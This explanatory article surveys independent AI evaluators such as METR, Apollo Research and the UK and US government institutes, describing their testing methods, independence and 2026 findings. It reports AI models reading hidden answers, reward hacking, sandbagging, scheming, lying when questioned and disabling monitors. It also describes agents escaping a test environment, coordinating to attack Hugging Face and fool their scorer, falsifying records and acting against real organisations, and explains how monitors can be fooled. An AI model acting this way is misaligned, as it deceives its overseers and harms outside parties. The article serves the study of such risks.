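# Independent AI evaluation organisations: METR, Apollo Research and the government AI institutes

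## What is an independent AI evaluation organisation?

An independent AI evaluation organisation tests the most capable AI models, or examines their developers' safety practices, without belonging to any of those developers. The best known are METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research nonprofit in the United States, and Apollo Research, which started in London. The UK and US governments run similar bodies, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), these organisations drew little public attention until late summer 2026. That September, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document of voluntary safety steps. One step, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*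 (2026), is to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models are called frontier labs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier while its performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. The paper defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that operates it. Verification is narrower and means confirming one specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. An audit is a systematic examination that gives outsiders assurance that a company's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard.

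An independent evaluator is an organisation that evaluates a lab's models or practices and that the lab neither owns nor controls. This definition is loose enough to include a consulting firm that the lab pays for the work, so "independent" covers some quite different arrangements.

### Why a lab's own tests may not satisfy outsiders

Frontier labs test their own models at length and report the results in a system card, the document that accompanies a release. One reason to want outside testing too is that the lab has a financial stake in the results. It decides how much caution is enough, and it loses ground to competitors if it waits. Brundage and colleagues describe how this puts pressure on internal safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. Results can suffer even when everyone is honest, because people in a close-knit team also talk themselves out of doubts. Thurnherr,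 Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, add that the size of the problem depends on how serious the risk is and whether anyone outside the lab can check the result.

Outsiders usually can't check an AI lab's claims about its own model, because the lab holds most of the evidence, including the model, the training records and the logs. A reader of a system card can rarely tell exactly what conditions a test was run under, whether the result would hold elsewhere, or whether the lab softened or left out a bad finding. Publishing everything would be a poor remedy, because some of the detail would help attackers or competitors, and much of it takes an expert to interpret. The proposed alternative, as in financial auditing, is for an outsider to see the confidential material and publish a conclusion.

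Several of the people who make this argument in *Frontier AI Auditing* work at METR, Apollo Research and other bodies that would do the auditing, so they have an interest in it. But the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry association, accepts much of the argument. Its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside assessments, used "where appropriate", can confirm safety claims and add methodological independence and expertise. The labs' own teams have far more computing power, staff and access than any outsider, so an outside test is often shallower than an internal one. It mainly adds credibility, and sometimes specialist knowledge that the lab lacks, such as virology.

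### What evaluators examine

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do at its best. A typical one tests whether a model could help someone with little biology training engineer a harmful pathogen.

A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. The evaluator might set a hard task, leave the answer key within reach, and watch whether the model does the work or reads the key. Business Standard, citing Business Insider, reports a similar case in which METR caught an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly accessing hidden information that could help it complete the tests. Apollo Research is best known for studying the propensity for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers in pursuit of goals they did not intend. Propensity results generalise poorly. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, told NPR that it is very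 hard to make test results informative about anything beyond the setting of the test. Evaluation awareness adds to the problem because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

Safeguard tests are attempts to defeat the protections around a model, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests or the software that monitors it. In early 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. Other groups specialise in jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Fewer groups have tested whether a lab would notice a harmful project split into innocent-looking pieces and spread across several accounts.

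An evaluator can also review a lab's own risk report without running any tests. The lab argues in the report that some risk is low, and the evaluator judges whether the evidence supports that claim. METR did this in October 2025 for Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model undermines the work of the company using it. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first to reach even the lowest of their four levels of audit assurance.

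Independent evaluators can investigate incidents after they happen. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research examined how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. METR dates their report to 26 August in its *Featured Research*.

At the end of 2025, most outside work with privileged access was still capability evaluation, though propensity evaluations were becoming more common. The mix has since shifted, at least at METR. Its list of updates for 2026, up to early November, has four reviews of risk reports, two attacks on monitoring systems and only two summaries of pre-release model evaluations.

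### An evaluation step by step

An evaluator that wants to test whether an unreleased model would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen starts by negotiating a contract with the lab, nearly always in confidence and from scratch. The contract settles which checkpoint (a saved version of the model) the evaluator will test, for how long, and with what access. Most evaluators get only black-box access, which lets them send prompts and read the answers. Gray-box access also shows some of the model's internal workings, such as its written reasoning, and white-box access includes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, asks for a version close to the one the lab will release and another without safety filters, because with the filters on, a refusal would hide what the model knows. METR's *How we protect confidential information*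 (2026) limits knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use a codename.

The evaluator then designs the tasks by working out how the harm could come about and turning the difficult steps into questions or exercises that a model can pass or fail. For the pathogen case, specialists might write problems about troubleshooting a laboratory method. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that much of this work needs no security clearance, because the test can use harmless material that requires the same skill.

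The evaluator then has to get the model to perform as well as it can, which the field calls elicitation. Nobody designs a model's abilities one by one, and a plain question may not reveal them. Evaluators try different prompts, give the model tools, train it further if the lab allows, and build scaffolding, which is software that breaks a task into parts and gives the model what it needs for each. Weak elicitation can produce a reassuring score even when the model has the ability being tested. A success therefore proves that the model can do the task, but a failure proves only that this team did not get it to do so with the methods and time it had.

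Brundage and colleagues list many problems with running a test, including tight limits on the number of queries, software faults that appear only after hours of testing, labs that substitute a weaker version of the model under heavy load without telling anyone, and updates during the test that invalidate earlier results.

Scoring is simple when a question has one right answer. A second language model often marks longer answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an association of government institutes, covers this practice in its guidance *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). Automated marking is practical for thousands of answers, but the evaluator then has to show that the marker is reliable.

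A high score is unreliable until the evaluator has ruled out cheating. The model may have seen the questions during training or found the answers during the test. SecureBio keeps some tasks secret and compares scores on those with scores on the rest; a large gap suggests a leak. It also puts canary strings in its tasks, which are unusual snippets of text that make a leaked task easy to find. The opposite problem is sandbagging, where a model scores below its ability. Thurnherr and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers prompted or trained models to hide particular skills.

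The evaluator then writes up the result. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends giving enough detail for a reader to judge the quality and limits of the work and, where feasible, for another evaluator to repeat it. The evaluator's report should include the model version, the tools and the length of access, but leave out most of the individual tasks, since a lab could train on them.

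The lab reads the draft before publication. SecureBio's terms let the lab identify confidential business information for removal, but not cut a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio also withholds anything that would help someone build a weapon, and it states whether the cuts materially affect its conclusions. The findings may appear as a few lines in the lab's system card, which often gives little of the method and sometimes omits the evaluator's name, so some evaluators publish their own report alongside it. An evaluation carried out in this way shortly before a model's public release is called a pre-deployment evaluation.

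### Legal forms and origins

Outside evaluators take three legal forms. CNBC reports that most are nonprofits, as METR is. Some are companies, such as the consulting firm Accenture, the first that Anthropic has named as an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the lab with continuing access to its systems and staff. UK AISI and CAISI are part of government. A government institute can use classified information and doesn't depend on the labs for business, but Thurnherr and colleagues expect it to be expensive and slow to build up new specialisms. Private organisations adapt faster and can hire specialists more freely, but those that depend on repeat business from the labs have a reason to please them.

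METR is the oldest of the four best-known bodies. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should be developing evaluations. She told TIME, for *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and expected to be more effective outside. She began alone at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a safety nonprofit, and called the project ARC Evals. The project announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and on 4 December 2023 it became METR, a separate nonprofit. METR later clarified that its early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others had piloted "informal" procedures, and that it had no formal arrangement with any of them as an evaluator.

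Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues launched Apollo Research in May 2023 to focus on deception by AI models. The British government set up a taskforce on advanced AI that same spring and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of the international summit it hosted at Bletchley Park. It renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US Department of Commerce also announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

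### Independence of money, method and publication

Financial independence means that the evaluator's income does not depend on the lab's approval. METR takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier labs, although it uses a large amount of free model access from the labs. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, discloses this, and refuses any payment that depends on the result. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two already run a joint business group.

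An evaluator has independence of method if it chooses the tests and interprets the results itself. A lab can reduce that independence, even if it pays the evaluator nothing, by withholding the version of the model that the best test would need.

Independence of publication means that the evaluator decides what to make public, and the lab can remove only narrow kinds of confidential material. Evaluators have had varying degrees of this independence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for allowing more editorial independence than in earlier engagements.

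An organisation can have one of these and lack another. An academic with a research grant and an ordinary customer account owes the lab nothing and can publish freely, but can run only the tests that the public product permits. A paid contractor may have far more access but may also worry about losing the next contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators should, at a minimum, have full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and have no significant commercial ties to the lab or rewards that depend on the outcome. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the last condition.

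Even an evaluator that met all these conditions would have no right to access a company's models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes independent evaluation as dependent on the goodwill of a few very valuable companies. These companies decide who gets access to their models and in what form. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe a model without an invitation risk losing their access or facing legal threats.

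## What do METR and Apollo Research do?

METR studies AI agents, which are models with the tools to carry out tasks on a computer, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It began by measuring what agents can do. More recently it has also examined whether agents might take actions nobody intended, and whether anyone would notice and contain them. Apollo Research has concentrated on scheming, though it now also offers software that monitors agents.

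### The time horizon

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which it introduced in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR times experts on a set of tasks, most of them in software, then gives the same tasks to AI agents and records how often they succeed. AI Directory mentions building a web app and solving a hard programming problem as examples of such tasks. Because the length refers to the human's time, a model with a one-hour horizon may finish a one-hour task in minutes.

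METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the logarithm of a task's length to the model's chance of success. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and k sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one half for any k, so H is the 50% time horizon.

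Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at each of four task lengths, with these invented results:

| Human time | Successes out of 100 | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80 | 4 to 1 |
| 30 minutes | 67 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 33 | 1 to 2 |
| 4 hours | 20 | 1 to 4 |

Each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, which corresponds to k = 1. The curve crosses 50% at one hour, so the model's 50% horizon is one hour even though no task in the set was that long. Its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Real results scatter around the curve, and METR chooses the values of H and k that fit them best.

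In January 2026, METR (2026) published Time Horizon 1.1, which uses a larger set of tasks. In its table, the 50% horizon rises from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR keeps up to date, listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is about the longest horizon the current tasks can reliably measure.

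The January figures give a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The whole series combines old and new estimates because METR did not retest the models from before 2023 on the new tasks. The choice of period makes a large difference to forecasts, since a year of growth from 320 minutes leads to about 19 hours at the slowest of these rates and about 92 hours at the fastest.

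A model with a 16-hour horizon can't necessarily take over two days of someone's work. It still fails half the time on tasks of that length, and the tasks have clear instructions and results that are easy to score. Much professional work has neither. Some apparent successes on METR's longest tasks also came from the agent hacking the test.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined whether a model would misuse its abilities and whether the company running it would catch the misuse, neither of which a time horizon measures. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how their own staff used AI agents. METR could also read the models' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before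 it acts. METR's announcement, reposted by backlist as *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, adds that each company received a private report and then approved the use of non-public evidence.

METR studied the danger of rogue deployments, in which a set of agents runs autonomously inside an AI company without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity.

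METR tested the agents' capabilities with six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. One benchmark, which METR built with the research institute Epoch AI, asks an agent to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Agents recreated some programs that would take a person weeks. They did well where progress was easy to check, and much worse at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

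To assess motive, METR collected incidents from system cards, private reports by the companies and its own tests. It plotted each incident by how far the agent had knowingly overstepped its instructions and how much it had done to hide this. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power. However, the motive for a rogue deployment could be ordinary. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* frames the question as why an agent would want to grab more computing power.

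Opportunity depended on the companies' monitoring. METR found that the most advanced models still needed to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, so a monitor that reads the reasoning would probably work. Monitoring had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. The METR researcher who attacked Anthropic's monitoring system acted as a hostile model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors had no access to the researcher's notes. METR judged that monitors with access to the notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately, and concluded that current models would find the same attack very hard.

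METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. But the agents could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or keep it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It did not claim that the agents could take over, as Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* points out.

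The reassuring part of this conclusion assumes that a company is actively looking and that models continue to reason in text that accurately reflects what they are doing. METR ran its own experiments on whether the reasoning was accurate, but it also relied partly on the companies' assurance that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. The findings apply only to the models of early 2026. METR addresses this by repeating the exercise periodically for each company, which it considers more promising than assessing one model at its public release.

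### Checking the labs' risk claims

METR has continued to review the labs' risk reports. In May 2026, it published its assessment of Anthropic's argument about the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would automate AI research with catastrophic results (METR, 2026). METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. It then updated its review to account for changes Anthropic planned to make.

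METR's reviews vary in depth. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and they call the review relatively lightweight. For a different section of the same August report, METR had about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

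A companion study examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main estimate, that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of a general capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Such informal estimates are much weaker evidence than the scores.

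Readers can't check most of this reasoning. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

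### The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave METR a real case of agents acting together against instructions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. The team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

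OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the team. The questions were which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, whether they collaborated, whether they concealed their actions, and whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

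The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers at some length. About 95% of the agents were instances of an internal research model, which the investigators could not run because OpenAI had deactivated it. Most or all of the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running without some of its usual safeguards.

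OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into that way. Agents given impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Some found that they could leave messages for agents in other test environments, and about 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board.

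According to Greenblatt's summary, within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked for any task in the benchmark. They didn't use it, because they assumed the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained answers. They spent most of their later effort on ways to fool the scorer. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on the transcript check, so the simple cheat would have worked.

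The agents divided up the work. One handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that an agent had falsified. All the falsifications the team found were small experiments, and whenever agents explained their interest in tampering, their aim was to deceive the scorer rather than a human.

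The investigators' best-supported findings are the number of agents and the scale of their communication. They tried to trace 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them, and they estimate that their transcripts cover the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Their account of the agents' reasons is less certain. They could not read a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was examining, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them.

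They also disclose a conflict of interest. A harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They write that this concern affected some judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

The investigation did not cover how the models came to behave this way. Shortly before, METR had described what such an inquiry would need. According to The Decoder, this includes searching the training data for similar episodes and, ideally, retraining without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changes. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models circumvented its isolation controls and acted against the goals of their assigned tasks.

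Anthropic found similar incidents in its own tests. It began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. By the next day it had identified three cases in which Claude models had gained access to outside organisations' systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, Reuters reported. METR's investigation of the four incidents is separate from its November study of AI research at Anthropic. METR does not appear to have published any findings from the investigation by mid-November 2026, so Anthropic's own account remains the main source.

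### How Apollo tests for scheming

In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, a talk about research that Apollo published in 2024, Meinke says a model can scheme only if it has a goal, is aware of its situation, and can work out that deception would serve the goal. A scheming evaluation creates a simulated setting in which all three conditions can be met.

The evaluator gives the model an ordinary task and some tools. The instructions may also give it a goal, sometimes with strong encouragement to pursue it above everything else. While working, the model comes across information that its goal conflicts with what its developers want. It can then raise the problem openly, accept the developers' wishes, or act covertly to protect the goal. Apollo also runs versions with no assigned goal or encouragement, to find out how much the behaviour depends on the instructions.

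The score is the share of runs in which the model acts covertly. Meinke's team separated covert subversion, where the model takes an unwanted action while avoiding detection, from deferred subversion, where it behaves well for now but for the wrong reasons. The chain of thought helps evaluators tell deliberate deception from a mistake. They can also question the model afterwards and record whether it admits what it did.

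Apollo needs to run each evaluation many times because scheming may be rare. Longterm Wiki gives a figure of 300 runs per model for each evaluation. If a model schemed on average once in every 1,000 runs, there would still be a 74% chance of seeing no scheming in 300 runs. Finding no cases therefore limits how high the rate is likely to be in that setting, but can't show that the model never schemes.

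In the 2024 tests, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus disabled a monitoring system after the researchers gave it a misaligned goal. OpenAI's o1 lied about its actions in more than 85% of cases when questioned afterwards. These results showed that the models of the time could scheme, but they were much weaker evidence of how often a model would do so in normal use, where nobody supplies the goal or sets up the opportunity.

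Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* accepts part of this criticism, acknowledging that the tests measure both the ability and the propensity to scheme and that the two are hard to separate. A model with a low score may have no inclination to deceive, or it may have missed the opportunity. The tests have still had practical uses, and in 2025 they led Apollo to advise against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4.

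### The anti-scheming study

Apollo and OpenAI next tested whether training could reduce the behaviour, and published the results in September 2025 as *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Deliberative alignment teaches a model a set of written principles and trains it to reason about them before it acts. OpenAI trained versions of its o3 and o4-mini models on principles that ruled out covert action and strategic deception.

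The researchers measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming in a test, as a stand-in for scheming. Covert actions are a broader category, since a model can hide a broken rule without a long-term plan. The researchers compared the models before and after training in 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, designed to differ substantially from the training material. A model that had only memorised the right responses to its training examples should have done badly.

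The rate of covert actions in o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and the training had made such mentions more likely. The researchers found that making a model more aware that it was being tested reduced how often it acted covertly, and making it less aware had the opposite effect.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of the runs where it doesn't recognise a test, and never in the runs where it does. Before training, it recognises 20% of the tests, so its overall rate is 8%. If training raises recognition to 80% and changes nothing else, the rate drops to 2%. The model looks four times safer, but it would still act covertly just as often when it thought the situation was real.

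The researchers could not rule out that awareness explained part of the reduction they measured. The training may well have had a real effect too, but the experiment can't establish how large it was. The method also relied on reading the models' reasoning, which the researchers warned was becoming harder as models moved away from standard English.

Apollo has since done more research with OpenAI on the same difficulty. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions one study of how awareness of evaluation and oversight changes models' behaviour. Another found that during reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for its results), models can increasingly favour what the grader wants over what the user asked for. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to understand their scorer showed a similar preference in an extreme form.

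### Apollo's work in 2026

Apollo still tests models for the labs' system cards. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a May 2026 test of Meta's Muse Spark that covered areas including sabotage, sandbagging and evaluation awareness. In July, Apollo reported no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison. How reassuring this is depends on how safe those models were.

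Apollo has also begun to argue that tests of a finished model can't settle the question. It proposes training-run assessments, in which an outsider examines intermediate checkpoints, the training tasks, the rewards, and how the developer responded to warning signs. By the end of training, a model may have learned to recognise tests, but an earlier checkpoint might still show the behaviour openly. The training records could also show whether the rewards encouraged it.

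Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines scheming narrowly, as any attempt by a model to subvert the mechanisms that align and control it or its successors. Apollo argues that to continue safely, a developer must be able to show that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests found no propensity for it, that no model attempted it during internal use, and that the developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred. Apollo began applying these criteria in a pilot inside OpenAI in November 2026.

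Apollo's other line of work is monitoring, which aims to catch bad behaviour during real use. In February 2026, Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* introduced Watcher, a product that companies use to monitor their coding agents. Watcher scores each action as the agent works and blocks those it rates as dangerous, such as leaking a password or deleting a code repository. According to Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve*, Apollo tuned the product on tens of thousands of records of real coding agents and more than 40 types of failure.

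Apollo Research, which sells Watcher, claims in *Announcing Watcher Live* that the product catches 93% of severe failures and wrongly flags fewer than 1% of harmless actions, at an added cost of 3% to 5%. Even if these figures hold, an agent that takes 2,000 harmless actions could trigger almost 20 false alarms, and Watcher would miss about 7 in every 100 severe failures. The figures also don't show how Watcher would perform against an agent that was trying to evade it, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic.

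Apollo does some work on that harder problem. Its *From Research to Product* describes a pilot in which Apollo attacked the monitoring system that decides whether Anthropic's coding agent may take its next action. In another study, Apollo had 16 language models rate the severity of coding agents' behaviour from 1 to 10, to compare how well the models would serve as monitors. In the longer term, it wants to learn how a developer could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on building extremely good monitors.

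### The two organisations' questions

METR mainly studies whether a company could lose control of its AI agents. This depends on the agents' abilities and conduct, the company's monitoring, and its capacity to shut the agents down. Apollo mainly studies whether a particular model tends to work covertly against its developers, and whether the developers could detect this. A weak model that often schemed would worry Apollo more than METR, because the company could easily contain it. METR could still consider a very capable model dangerous if it broke rules to finish its tasks, even if it had no hidden long-term goal.

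METR and Apollo Research also give different weight to artificial tests. METR's Frontier Risk Report put little weight on propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations of misalignment, and relied more on real incidents. Real incidents avoid the risk that a model recognises a contrived scenario, but they provide evidence only after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed. Apollo Research argues that a sufficiently capable scheming model would follow instructions whenever it was observed, which would leave few incidents to collect.

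Both organisations have responded by asking to see more of what happens inside the labs. METR wants to assess companies periodically rather than one model at a time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development.

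## What do the government institutes do?

UK AISI and CAISI test many of the same models as METR and Apollo Research, and they also need the labs' consent. But they work for governments, which can give them public money and classified information, and can also rename them, redirect them or replace their leaders. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, is in a stronger legal position because it can demand access to a model.

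### UK AISI's work

UK AISI's mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of advanced AI. It began testing unreleased models in the winter of 2023–24. A year later, UK AISI and its US counterpart published joint pre-deployment evaluations of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testing often continues after a lab announces a model, because the lab may keep improving it.

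AISI tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and how well they work as agents. For these capability tests, labs let AISI disable some of their filters. It also tests safeguards, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that covers both capability and safeguard testing.

AISI made its testing software, Inspect, open source in spring 2024. Evaluators can use Inspect to set a model tasks, give it tools, hold a conversation with it over several turns and have a second model mark its answers. In November 2024, AISI added dozens of ready-made evaluations. A small research group can now run some of the same tests as a government institute, which also makes the institute's results easier to check.

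The institute also funds outside research. In October 2024 it offered grants of up to £200,000 for work on how society can cope with AI's risks, and 20 projects received them. The Alignment Project, a larger fund with outside partners, supports research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. By February 2026 it had £27 million and was funding 60 projects.

Much of AISI's advice to ministers is private, so outsiders can't easily judge it, but some of its work for governments is public. It coordinated the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and in December 2025 it published a Frontier AI Trends Report based on two years of evaluations. It also works on cybersecurity with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which publishes advice for businesses.

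The British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Research on keeping control of AI systems continued. AISI set out its approach to loss of control the following month, and the Alignment Project made its first grants a year later.

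### The simulated network attack

AISI's best-known cyber test is The Last Ones, a simulated company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Most earlier tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model exploits a single weakness to retrieve hidden text. These challenges test one skill at a time, but a real attack requires linking many steps across several machines.

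In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished. Opus 4.6 would have scored zero if only complete attacks counted, even though it typically got halfway.

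The network was an easier target than most large companies' systems because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. Mythos Preview also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a second simulation that involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test gave little evidence about its skill with the equipment.

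A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two checkpoints were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap as large as 3 against 6 would appear more than a third of the time. The success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, makes luck a less likely explanation. An evaluator who tests one checkpoint may therefore underestimate a later version with the same name.

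AISI measures the pace of progress with a time horizon like METR's, using its own set of narrower cyber tasks and an 80% success rate. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), while attempts on The Last Ones could use 40 times as many. The limit understates what the models can do, but without it they succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

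In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which would almost triple it in a year. By February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate that would multiply it by almost 6 in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

Leaving out any single model moves the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's software tasks give a similar figure of 4.2 months. The estimate is weakest for the longest tasks. Only six take a human eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so they no longer show its limit. AISI says it is building harder simulations with active defences.

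### The runs with live internet access

AISI's next major cyber report described a test that went wrong. In late July 2026, AISI was comparing an old simulated network with a new one, in 122 runs across seven models. It had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the labs' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

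According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents in 10 of the runs had acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They occurred in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs and none of the 44 runs by the other five models.
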